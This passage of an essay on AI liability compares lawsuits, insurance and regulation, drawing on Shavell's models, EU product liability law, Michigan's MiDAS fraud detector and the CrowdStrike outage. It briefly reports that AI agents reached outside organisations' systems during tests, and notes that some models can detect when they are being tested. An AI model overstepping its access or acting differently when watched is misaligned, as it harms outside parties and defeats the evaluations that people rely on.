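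Even generous access to court may not be enough. In the earlier example, if victims sued over every harm that people noticed and traced, courts would still deal with only 9% of the harms to non-customers, and ordinary damages would be too low to make the fix worth buying. Courts could close the gap with punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the wrongdoer. An award of about $22,000 per successful claim would make the fix worth buying. Making the developer bear the full harm would take an award of $111,000, the same amount a tax authority would have to charge, or about $10 in punitive damages for every $1 of compensation. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards with a double-digit ratio would be constitutional. Courts also reserve punitive damages for especially bad conduct, which usually rules out cases of ordinary carelessness.

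The economic loss rule is a further obstacle. In many courts, a person who loses only money because of a stranger's negligence cannot recover it. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for the income they lost when residents moved away. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because the leak had not injured the businesses' owners or damaged their property. If an AI agent disabled a payment network, shops that lost a day's sales would face the same difficulty. The airline passengers who sued CrowdStrike after its faulty update also sought compensation largely for lost money and time.

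Courts generally don't award damages for financial losses that involve no injury or property damage. One accident can reduce the income of thousands of businesses, their suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers, with no obvious point at which to cut off claims. Customers may also take their business from one shop to another, so total claims can exceed the harm to society. Some courts make exceptions when the defendant could foresee exactly who would suffer. But software failures often cost people money without damaging anything they own, so the rule removes a large part of the cost that liability was supposed to impose.

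### A harm larger than the firm

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) examines wrongdoers who can't pay the full damages they owe. A firm with $10 million treats a $100 million accident as if it were a $10 million one, since it can lose no more than it has. Under strict liability it therefore takes too little care. It also has less reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. When Shavell compared liability with regulation, he counted this problem among the reasons to regulate in advance.

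Dean Ball, a policy writer who formerly advised the Trump White House on AI, applied the point to Anthropic, which he valued at $800 billion. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes his hypothetical, in which a malicious user of an Anthropic model carries out a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. If the chance of this is 0.1% a year, the expected harm is $5 billion a year. The company can lose no more than its value, so its expected loss is at most $0.8 billion a year, or 16% of the expected harm. Ball concluded that firms have "little incentive" to avoid such disasters if doing so is costly now.

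Baker thinks this is too pessimistic, and his figures help to show why. He uses a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm and assumes that the company is already bankrupt at $400 billion of damages, because much of its market value is goodwill that would vanish. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company's expected loss is only $40 million, or 8% as much. However, the first safety measures are usually the most effective. When Baker builds this into his model, the company spends $13.3 million on safety, against an ideal of $35.2 million. That is 38% of the ideal, which looks much better than 8%, but it still leaves over $100 million of expected harm, compared with less than $9 million at the ideal.

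Shavell showed that negligence can do better than strict liability here. On Ball's figures, a precaution that cost $600 million a year and halved the risk would save society $2.5 billion a year. Under strict liability it would save the company only $400 million, so the company would decline it. Under negligence, a company that took the precaution would owe nothing if disaster struck anyway. It would therefore avoid its whole expected loss of $800 million, so it would pay the $600 million. This works only if the company knows in advance which precautions a court will demand, and no court has yet specified them for a new kind of disaster.

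Compulsory insurance is one response to the problem. The developer would pay for the risk every year, even when nothing happened, and the insurer would have its own money at stake. But someone must be able to pay the claim. American law requires nuclear power companies to buy private cover and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, about 0.3% of Ball's $5 trillion. An AI insurer with the same limit would lose $16 billion whether the damage was $16 billion or $5 trillion, so it too would have little financial reason to care how far the damage exceeded its limit. Its inspections could still help if the precautions that prevent smaller disasters also prevent the largest ones.

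Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe through a series of smaller damages awards before it happens, since they could not pay for the catastrophe itself. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he discusses letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". If a model does modest harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took.

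The size of each award depends on how often near misses happen. In Ball's case, the expected harm beyond what the company could pay is $4.2 billion a year. If near misses had a 10% chance of happening each year, damages of $42 billion for each one would cover that amount. If the chance were 1%, each award would have to be $420 billion, which might again make the company insolvent. If the disaster came without a near miss first, nobody would collect these damages. Even a $42 billion award would be 420 times the compensation for a near miss that did $100 million of harm, so it would be very hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's guidance on the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. The proposal is a good answer to dangers that cause near misses first, if judges or legislators are willing to adopt it.

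### Who can claim in Europe

The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing liability rules for software. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software and AI systems and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by that date. Free and open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it commercially.

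Any natural person who suffers damage the directive covers can claim, whether or not they bought the product. Companies can't claim for their own losses. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A bystander hurt by a defective robot could therefore recover compensation, but Replit's customer probably couldn't recover any for a deleted business database. The directive doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely economic loss on their own, so a job applicant rejected by a biased model would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

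The victim must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, which is one of the main difficulties in suing AI developers, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's account is likely to be true. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, so victims may still go uncompensated if the damage exceeds what the manufacturer can pay.

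The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people suing under national fault-based rules. De Chiara and colleagues note that it would have eased the burden of proof for a broader range of damages, possibly including discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the systems of outside organisations during tests revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says some members of the European Parliament see legislative gaps that leave people and businesses exposed to such experiments. The product directive would probably be little help to a business that an agent hacked during a test, because it excludes companies' losses and gives a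 manufacturer a defence if it had not yet put the product on the market or into service.

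## The case for oversight before harm occurs

Advocates of oversight would have preferred that someone check those tests before the AI agents reached outside organisations. Oversight can include approval before release, which Sacks opposes, but also transparency and audit standards, which he would accept.

### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell studied firms that can't pay damages as part of a broader comparison of liability and regulation. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), which a law journal published in 1984, compares the two using four questions about a risky activity: whether the regulator or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

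Firms usually know more than regulators about their own AI systems. A developer knows its training data and test results, and a bank knows how it uses a lending model. This favours liability, which leaves the firm to decide how careful to be. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that neural networks are hard to interpret, so a developer may honestly underestimate a danger and spend too little on preventing it. Regulators can also know things that individual firms don't. An agency that collects incident reports from every developer may see a pattern in them, and a government may have classified knowledge of how hard a biological weapon is to build.

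The question about payment favours liability for ordinary accidents at large developers, and oversight wherever the developer would be judgment-proof.

The chance that a company escapes a lawsuit matters most when the people it harms are not its customers. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives two examples of harms that may not lead to a lawsuit, those that are hard to trace to their source and those spread over many people. Job applicants rejected by a biased model may face both problems, and future people can't sue anyone today. Taki Allen faced neither problem, because he could name the detector that flagged him, and he has sued its maker.

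Courts have an advantage in running costs because they act only after harm. Suppose 10,000 businesses use AI to screen job applicants and 100 of them wrong somebody in a year. Courts would examine at most 100 businesses, but a regulator that inspected everyone would examine 10,000. Shavell (2012) showed that this makes negligence rules cheaper to enforce than regulation, and that courts should therefore examine conduct in more detail than inspectors do. Each lawsuit is expensive, though. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Also, only a few companies train frontier models, so inspecting all of them would cost little compared with the damage a bad model could do.

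By these tests, courts are well suited to visible, moderate harms caused by solvent firms, and regulators to harms that are hidden or enormous. Shavell thought existing law broadly followed this pattern, since it leaves typical accidents mainly to liability and directly regulates serious hazards to health and the environment.

### Why one system may not be enough

Many activities fall between these extremes, and Shavell stressed that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. In his model, a firm spends x on care, has an accident with probability p(x), and then does harm h. Society wants to minimize

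x + p(x)h

The firm, however, expects victims to sue only with probability q, and it can pay no more than its assets, y. It therefore minimizes

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

and takes too little care if q is below 1 or y is below h. The regulator can compel care, but it can't tell which firms are the dangerous ones. It has to set one standard for all of them, based on the average risk.

The table gives an invented example in which half of all developers could cause $4 million of harm and the other half $196 million. All of them could pay the damages, and a developer that spends x million dollars on care has an accident with probability 1/(1 + x).

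| | Low-risk developer spends | High-risk developer spends | Average cost of care and accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $1m | $13m | $15m |
| Standard alone | $9m | $9m | $19m |
| Liability alone, 25% chance of a lawsuit | Nothing | $6m | $19m |
| Both, 25% chance of a lawsuit | $1m | $6m | $18.5m |
| Liability alone, 9% chance of a lawsuit | Nothing | $3.2m | $26.9m |
| Both, 9% chance of a lawsuit | $9m | $9m | $19m |

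If victims sue after a quarter of accidents, the standard alone does as well as liability alone. Using both does slightly better, because the regulator can lower the standard to suit low-risk developers and rely on the fear of lawsuits to make the others spend more. If victims sue after only 9% of accidents, the share of harms to non-customers that people noticed and traced in the earlier example, liability adds nothing, because it would never make a developer spend more than the standard already requires.

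A regulator that could tell the two kinds of developer apart would do much better than any of these arrangements. It would reach the ideal by requiring $1 million of care from one and $13 million from the other. That makes it valuable to find out how dangerous a product is before it is widely used.

### Testing, approval and payment

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that can learn about its product's dangers by testing it. The developer first chooses how novel an algorithm to build. More novelty makes the product more useful but its effects on outsiders less certain. The developer can then sell to everyone at once or try the product on a small group, and either choice reveals the harm. In a second period, it decides whether to sell to everyone or withdraw the product.

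The product harms every household, including those that didn't buy it. The developer suffers as much as one household does, and it ignores the harm to the rest. Let R be the revenue from selling to everyone, D the harm to each household and N the number of households. The developer is a monopolist that charges users the full value of the product, so R also measures their benefit. The developer will sell if

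D ≤ R

but society gains only if

(N + 1)D ≤ R

With 999 households and $1 million in revenue, the product does more harm than good once it costs each household over $1,000. The developer would keep selling it until the harm reached $1 million per household.

A regulator that must approve AI products can block the ones that are too risky. Guerreiro and colleagues find that approval alone isn't enough, because the developer still chooses what to build. It collects the gains from novelty and bears only its own small part of the harm, so it builds something riskier than society would want.

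In this version, if the developer must pay for all the damage its product causes, its profit equals society's gain, so it makes the right choices about novelty, testing and release without further orders.

The result changes if the developer can't owe more than its revenue. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the product will do $20,000 of harm to each household, and otherwise it does none. The expected harm is $2 million, twice the revenue, so testing first would be better for society. But the developer would owe at most $1 million if the harm occurred, so it expects to pay only $100,000. After subtracting the $2,000 of harm it expects to suffer itself, it expects to gain $898,000 by selling to everyone immediately. If the harm appears, the developer will withdraw the product because damages would take all its revenue, but only after the public has suffered for a full period.

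Compulsory testing shows the developer whether a product is harmful while few people are exposed, and even capped liability then gives it a reason to withdraw a harmful one. The developer also chooses the right amount of novelty, without an official having to approve the release. Some products that are safe enough to sell immediately must wait, but the loss is small if the test is short. Testing doesn't work without liability, because the developer can ignore a bad result.

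A later version of the paper reaches a different conclusion. In it, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that the regulator can't observe what they believe. If the developer in the example thought the chance of harm was 1%, it would expect to owe about $200,000 even under full liability, and it would release the product untested. The regulator could charge the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects, but the ideal charge depends on the developer's beliefs, and a developer could reduce its bill by pretending to be pessimistic. The best policy in this version is for the regulator to decide how many people may take part in the test and then approve or forbid the full release. This policy works even when liability is limited.

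Approval works in the 2025 version partly because the developer has already designed its algorithm. In the 2023 version, the developer also chose what to build, and approval failed because of that choice. Developers are also probably not always more optimistic than regulators. In September 2026 Amodei, who runs an AI company, was more worried about AI than Sacks, who advises the government, although a chief executive can fear AI in general and still be too confident about his own product. Both versions assume that the regulator wants what is best for society and that testing is informative. The second assumption is less safe for models that can detect when they are being tested.

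### What rivals do to caution

The model by Guerreiro and colleagues has only one developer, so it leaves out the danger that developers will test less to beat a rival. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, gave an early account of that danger. If the first company to launch earns the most, each developer can gain by testing less, and its rivals then test less to keep up. If everyone halves their testing, nobody gains a lead, and they all end up with more dangerous products than they wanted.

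They asked why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race in this way, and answered that regulation, liability and market pressure together have made unsafe drugs too costly to sell. They thought all three were weaker for AI, and expected developers to spend too little on preventing harm to third parties and future generations, who can't penalize the developers. They conceded that their argument holds only if being first is a real advantage, and that companies which enter a market later often do better. Tsoy's result that competition can raise safety doesn't contradict them, because the firms in his model compete on the cost of accidents and gain nothing from launching early.

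The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) describes related market failures. The pace of development can push companies to put speed before managing risks, and companies have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves.

Askell and colleagues' paper mainly proposed that developers cooperate. They thought AI regulation would be hard to design, and that strict national rules might lead companies to move abroad. But competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout warns that an exemption could let the big AI companies form a cartel free from the usual pressure of liability.

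### The aviation example

Marcus wants both liability and regulation, and he used aviation to explain why. "We would not have safe commercial aviation without multilevel regulation," he wrote. Regulators approve the design of an aircraft before it carries passengers, license its pilots and check its maintenance. Investigators examine crashes, and victims' families can still sue. Marcus also quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who points out that cars, drugs and financial services have standards, verification and incident reporting as well as liability.

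Airlines face strong market pressure to be safe because a crash kills their own customers. Nobody knows how safe flying would have become with only that pressure and lawsuits. But if aviation needed regulation even so, products that harm people who aren't customers, and so can't stop buying, probably need it more.

Rules made in advance can also help the companies that obey them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts make mistakes and that the fear of unpredictable damages discourages useful activity. A regulator can set a safety standard beforehand and let compliance reduce, or in some cases remove, the damages a company might owe. Sacks fears that regulation will replace product liability in this way. How far a legislature should let compliance reduce liability depends on how good the standard is.

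### When the regulator is the problem

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists call this regulatory capture. If a rule brings one company $100 million and costs a million citizens $100 each, the company has good reason to lobby for it, but hardly any citizen will spend a day fighting it. Stigler thought protection from new competitors was often what industries wanted most. Part of his evidence was that American states in the 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits for lorries where lorries threatened the railways more.

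Senator Josh Hawley made the same objection at a Senate hearing in May 2023, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He had some reason for suspicion, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just proposed an agency to license the most capable models. Teachout, who wants tougher enforcement of existing law, also thinks companies can control new regulators far more easily than old ones.

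Oversight can be too weak even in aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the aircraft's certification work, and a congressional investigation blamed the agency for grossly insufficient oversight.

Boeing's engineers knew more about the aircraft than the officials did, and AI developers have a similar advantage over regulators. A regulator that can't judge a model for itself has to trust the developer or hire the developer's former staff. If it guesses, it may be too strict or too lenient. In the table, the uniform standard makes low-risk developers spend nine times what they should and lets high-risk developers spend too little.

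Compliance costs can also protect the largest companies from competition. A $5 million audit is trivial for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, but it would take half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. Lawmakers can exempt small firms from some requirements. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Such an exemption would be a mistake if a small firm could do as much damage as a large one.

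These objections are serious, but some also apply to liability. Companies can lobby legislatures to limit lawsuits, and Teachout says that a federal law, Section 230, protected internet platforms from ordinary negligence claims for three decades. A government can also weaken a regulator without industry's help, as recently happened to the US consumer finance regulator. Teachout proposes spreading enforcement among federal agencies, state attorneys general and private citizens, so that a company that captures one still has to fear the others.

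### Michigan's fraud detector

Sometimes the public authority itself causes the error. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that cost about $47 million, to detect fraudulent benefit claims. One of its methods was to spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, the system would calculate earnings of about $460 for every week, including the weeks without work. It would then treat the claim as suspicious.

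It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the person didn't answer within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without human review. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system made alone and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were wrong. About 44% of the findings that also involved staff were wrong. Michigan falsely accused roughly 40,000 people in total. They couldn't take their claims to another agency, and the agency kept the penalties, so it made money from its mistakes.

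Lawsuits did much to correct the system. Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and later that year the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. In a 2017 settlement, it agreed to review past cases, and the state refunded about $21 million. The victims also wanted compensation for the harm the accusations had caused, including bankruptcies. The state resisted until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, nine years after the system was first used.

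Supporters of liability can fairly point out that courts corrected a government failure, but the delay supports Marcus's complaint that litigation can take a decade. Carefully checking 20 findings before the launch would have been much faster and, with an error rate of 93%, would almost certainly have exposed the fault. But the agency had little reason to run such a check. Someone independent of the agency would have needed the power to require one, which is hard to arrange when the state has to supervise itself.

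### Questions of fact

Much of the dispute between the three positions depends on questions that evidence could answer:

- When a product harms outsiders, do its paying customers suffer too, and do enough of them leave to make the seller fix it?
- Do buyers punish a vendor for errors that hurt only other people?
- Do companies repair faults that affect only a small group of their customers?
- When a regulator steps back, do companies keep correcting their errors about people who can't take their business elsewhere?
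- When AI developers have fixed something that harmed outsiders, were they responding to lost sales, lawsuits, regulators, bad publicity or their own convictions?
- Can victims find out what harmed them and prove it in court, and can the developer pay?
- Can a regulator recognize a dangerous product before its release, and will it act when the industry objects?
- Does anyone who pays or owns a developer today lose money because of harm to people who are not yet born?

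## Does harm to outsiders reach a software seller through its customers?

CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It harmed businesses that paid CrowdStrike to protect those computers, as well as airline passengers and hospital patients who were not its customers and had mostly never heard of it. Because the same mistake hurt both groups on the same day and was clearly CrowdStrike's, the aftermath shows how much pressure each group could put on the company.

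### One file, sent to everyone

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where attackers can't easily switch it off but an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new attacks. According to the company's later analysis, the file it sent that morning made Falcon look for a 21st item of data when the rest of the program supplied only 20. Falcon then tried to read memory past the end of the data, and Windows crashed.

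CrowdStrike sent the file to customers all over the world at once and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Computers that kept crashing couldn't download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 over five days, disrupting 1.3 million people's journeys. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses.

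Harm to patients is much harder to count. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a system they built to detect ransomware attacks on American hospitals. It tried to contact the hospitals' computers over the internet every few hours. They counted a disruption when unusually few computers answered compared with the previous two weeks, or when a service for sharing patient records stopped replying. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. They also tried to work out what each of 1,098 affected services did, and judged that 239 related directly to patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

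CrowdStrike told *Wired* that the study was "junk science", because the researchers had not checked whether the affected networks used its software and because a Microsoft cloud service had failed at about the same time. The objection has some force. The record-sharing services failed 128 times on 19 July, compared with an average of six times a day in the previous two weeks, but the scans can't separate CrowdStrike's share of those failures from Microsoft's. They also can't show whether any patient was harmed. Tully and colleagues knew of no American organisation able to track such failures nationally as they happen. Many harms to patients may therefore have led to no lost sales, because nobody noticed or recorded them.

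### What the customers did

Few customers left CrowdStrike after the outage. In its *Current Report* (2025), the company reported gross retention of 97% six months later, meaning that the customers who had left accounted for only 3% of the previous year's recurring revenue. At first, customers may have stayed more because of their contracts than out of loyalty. Most sign up for more than a year, and CrowdStrike warned investors that some might still leave when their contracts ended. Two years after the outage, there was little sign that they had, and CrowdStrike (2026) reported that gross retention had risen.

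CrowdStrike's customers bought less than they otherwise might have. Net retention is this year's recurring revenue from last year's customers, as a percentage of what they paid last year. It fell from 119% in January 2024 to 112% in January 2025. Existing customers as a group were still paying more each year, but the increase had shrunk. New recurring revenue, the amount by which yearly subscription income grew, fell from $875.5 million to $806.7 million. The company offered customers discounts, extra modules, professional services, easier payment terms or longer subscriptions, and new sales took longer to close.

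These annual figures understate the reaction because nearly half of CrowdStrike's financial year had passed before the outage. The table therefore groups the company's quarterly new recurring revenue into years that begin in August.

| Three months ending in | Year before the outage | First year after | Second year after | Third year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | $223m | $153m | $265m | $419m |
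| January | $282m | $224m | $331m | |
| April | $212m | $194m | $256m | |
| July | $218m | $221m | $333m | |
| Total | $935m | $792m | $1,185m | |

CrowdStrike added 15% less recurring revenue in the year after the outage than in the year before it. In the worst quarter, it added 31% less than a year earlier. The effect on revenue was real, but it faded quickly. In the second year, the company added 27% more than it had before the outage. In the most recent quarter it added a record amount, 58% more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026).

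The company's chief executive, George Kurtz, attributed much of its growth in 2026 to businesses that had decided they needed protection for their AI systems. Sales might have grown even faster without the outage, though nobody can observe by how much. The growth therefore does not show that customers simply forgave the company.

CrowdStrike's shortfall in the first year was $143 million of annual revenue, on which it earns a gross margin of about 80%. If that business had stayed lost for five years, the company would have lost about $570 million in gross profit. Its other costs from the outage came to about $181 million by July 2026, after insurance. The total is roughly $750 million, or about a seventh of what Parametrix estimated the largest American companies had lost. The true figure could be higher, because sales had been growing before the outage, or lower, because they recovered so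 fast. Either way, customers recovered or withheld much less than the outage cost them, but far more than CrowdStrike would have spent testing the file on a few computers first.

### What investors noticed

Investors reacted faster than customers. CrowdStrike's shares fell 11% on the day of the outage and were down by more than a third within about two weeks. The loss didn't last, and according to CrowdStrike's annual report, an investor who held the shares from January 2024 to January 2026 earned 51%, the same as the Nasdaq 100 index of large companies. Shareholders who sued over the company's statements about its testing lost in January 2026.

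Economists have used such price movements to measure the cost of security failures. They estimate how much a share would have moved if it had followed the market as usual, then subtract that from its actual movement. If a share that normally moves in step with the market rises 0.4% on a day when the market rises 1%, they attribute the shortfall of 0.6 percentage points to the news.

That is about the average loss Telang and Wattal (2007) found for software makers when someone disclosed a security flaw in one of their products. The loss was greater if the maker had no patch ready. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found that companies that suffered a breach lost an average of 2.1% within two days. Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) found a clear fall only when intruders had reached confidential data.

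These studies support the view that markets punish insecure software, sometimes before anyone has exploited the flaw, but they don't show whose harm investors were responding to. A share price falls when investors expect lower profits, whether because customers will leave, victims will sue or a regulator will fine the company. If a flaw hurts only people who can't reduce the company's profits in any of these ways, and nobody does so on their behalf, a well-informed investor has no reason to sell. The two-week fall in CrowdStrike's share price may also have been an overreaction. If so, studies that cover only a few days could exaggerate the punishment.

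### The passengers' lawsuit

The passengers had no Falcon subscription to cancel, so eight of them sued CrowdStrike on behalf of everyone whose flight the outage had delayed or cancelled. Two of the eight, Alicia and Philip Kirby, had paid for new flights, hotels, clothes and medication, and had used up holiday to cover the days of work they missed. The passengers alleged that CrowdStrike had been negligent in developing and testing the update. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the case on 18 June 2025 without deciding whether CrowdStrike had been negligent (*Order*, 2025).

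The obstacle was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which freed American airlines to set their own fares and routes. It also barred states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, because Congress didn't want differing state rules to replace the federal ones it was removing. Negligence claims fall under state law, and the judge held that these were about airline service: late flights, rebooking, baggage, and the hotels and meals that stranded passengers needed. The Act would have blocked these claims against the airlines, and it also blocked them against CrowdStrike as the airlines' supplier, even though the company sells the same software to many other industries.

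The judge also considered what would happen if the passengers won. Security companies would have a reason to change how they served airlines, and would probably charge them more to cover the risk of lawsuits. He counted this against the claim because it would affect the airlines' services and perhaps their prices. An economist who followed Pigou would count it in the claim's favour, because the higher price would give airlines a reason to look for a safer supplier. But Congress had decided to leave airline service to competition, and the judge had to apply the law as it stood.

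The act still lets passengers sue over physical injuries caused by the way an aircraft is flown or maintained, so a supplier whose software fault led to a crash might well owe damages. It applies only to aviation, but the economic loss rule could defeat many of the same claims in other industries, such as those from stranded rail passengers. The European Union's new product liability law doesn't cover purely financial losses either.

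The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal in a one-word ruling on 20 May 2026. Two weeks later, Chiem (2026) reported in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* that the passengers had asked all the court's judges to reconsider. The outcome is unclear, but American appeal courts rarely grant such requests.

Delta has done better so far. It sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed some of its claims but let others go ahead, including one for gross negligence. CrowdStrike said in the *Commitments and Contingencies* section of its annual report, filed in March 2026, that the two sides were still gathering evidence. Delta may not win, but unlike the passengers, it had a contract with CrowdStrike and could also complain about what the update had done to its own computers.

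CrowdStrike has compensated customers, but its accounts mention no payment to passengers or patients. Customers received the discounts and extra modules, and the company offered some of them cash settlements. The settlements were small, and insurance covered all of them. Most of the $178 million that CrowdStrike spent on the outage in the first two financial years was recorded under general and administrative expenses, the category that normally includes lawyers' fees. Some of that must have gone on defeating the passengers' suit, so the suit did cost CrowdStrike something.

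### From the passenger to the airline to the seller

Passengers are customers of the airlines, which are customers of CrowdStrike. If passengers make an airline pay for their losses, and the airline recovers its own losses from CrowdStrike, the cost of the harm reaches CrowdStrike even though the passengers can't sue it.

The first half of this worked fairly well. Delta told investors that the outage had cost it about $500 million, much of it in refunds, reimbursed expenses, and compensation in cash and air miles. Some of that was goodwill towards passengers who might otherwise have booked with a rival. But airlines in the United States must refund passengers who decide not to travel after a cancellation, and the Department of Transportation also treated the outage as within the airlines' control, which obliged them to honour their promises of meals and hotels. So the loss moved from passengers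 to airlines partly because of a regulator, and only some of it moved, since a refund doesn't pay for a missed day of work.

The second half has worked badly. CrowdStrike's lawyers say that its contract with Delta limits damages to less than $10 million. If they are right, CrowdStrike would pay at most 2% of Delta's loss, though Delta could escape the limit by proving its claim of gross negligence. The lawyers also blame Delta for its slow recovery, and other airlines were indeed flying normally again days earlier. To that extent, Delta was responsible for some of the passengers' losses, and CrowdStrike should not have to bear them.

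An airline can also pressure its supplier without suing, by leaving or demanding a lower price. Airlines that had just paid for thousands of hotel rooms had more reason to do this than other buyers. CrowdStrike doesn't publish its sales to airlines, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 15% shortfall came from buyers passing on their customers' losses rather than buyers angry about their own losses.

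In 2017, the NotPetya virus spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and disabled companies around the world. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) compares the companies that the virus hit directly with other companies that bought from them. The damage to the buyers' profits was several times as large as the damage to the companies hit directly. Buyers with few alternative suppliers had worse losses, and some buyers later switched suppliers.

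This is good evidence that a company may lose business when its computers fail and the failure harms customers further down the supply chain. But the customers who moved were businesses with large, repeated orders and purchasing departments, and a family that flies once a year has less influence. The study also doesn't show that the companies whose computers failed then punished whoever had supplied the faulty software, which would have to happen for CrowdStrike to lose business over the harm to airline passengers.

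### Why CrowdStrike changed its releases

Passengers did benefit afterward, because CrowdStrike made another such outage less likely. On 24 July 2024, five days after the crash, it published a plan to test its small files more thoroughly and send them out in stages, starting with a small group of computers. It also promised to let customers choose when to receive the files. If the faulty file had gone to 1% of the machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and most passengers would have caught their flights.

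No court had ordered the changes, and they came before the first lawsuit that CrowdStrike lists in its accounts, which was filed on 30 July. The company had other reasons to hurry. Its customers were furious, its shares had fallen by about a quarter, and a committee of Congress had written on 22 July to ask Kurtz to testify. It must also have expected to be sued. These pressures arrived together, so no one can say exactly how much each mattered. Still, customers ask for control over the timing of updates, and a company worried mainly about Congress or the courts would have had less reason to offer it. CrowdStrike was most likely trying to keep its customers, and this supports the case for trusting the market.

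It was easy for the market to succeed in this case because the changes were cheap and protected customers and outsiders equally. CrowdStrike (2026) attributed only about $9 million of its research and development spending over two years to the outage. That may not include everything it spent on safer releases, but it is tiny beside annual revenue of $4 billion. A computer that doesn't crash is good for both the airline and the passengers in the queue, so CrowdStrike would have had ample reason to make the changes even if it had ignored the passengers completely.

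The correction also came late. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program itself in stages. It did not do the same for the small files because they describe new attacks, and a customer who receives one a day late is exposed for a day longer. Buyers could see and compare speed but not the risk of a worldwide crash, and before July 2024 neither customers nor investors had pushed the company hard enough to remove that risk. A rule requiring staged releases might have prevented the outage, but it would have slowed protection against attackers.

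Microsoft has since introduced a similar rule, which requires security companies in its programme for antivirus makers to release updates gradually and monitor the results. Microsoft is a competitor of CrowdStrike rather than a regulator, but it controls Windows, and its own customers had blamed it for the crashes. A company in that position can sometimes protect outsiders when the seller's own customers haven't thought to ask for it.

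### When the repair helps only other people

The security researcher Ross Anderson described a harder kind of case in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Criminals often take over thousands of badly protected computers and use them to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The owner of each computer may notice nothing. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own machines but wouldn't spend even a dollar to stop those machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. A software maker that fixed such a weakness would help the website owners, who are not its customers, and the people paying for the fix would hardly notice it.

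Anderson thought sellers had further reasons to neglect security. Software becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it, so the company that gets ahead early may keep the whole market. Sellers therefore have reason to release a product quickly and repair it later. A seller also needs other companies to write programs that work with its own, and strict security makes their work harder. The seller can attract those companies by leaving security weak and letting users deal with the consequences.

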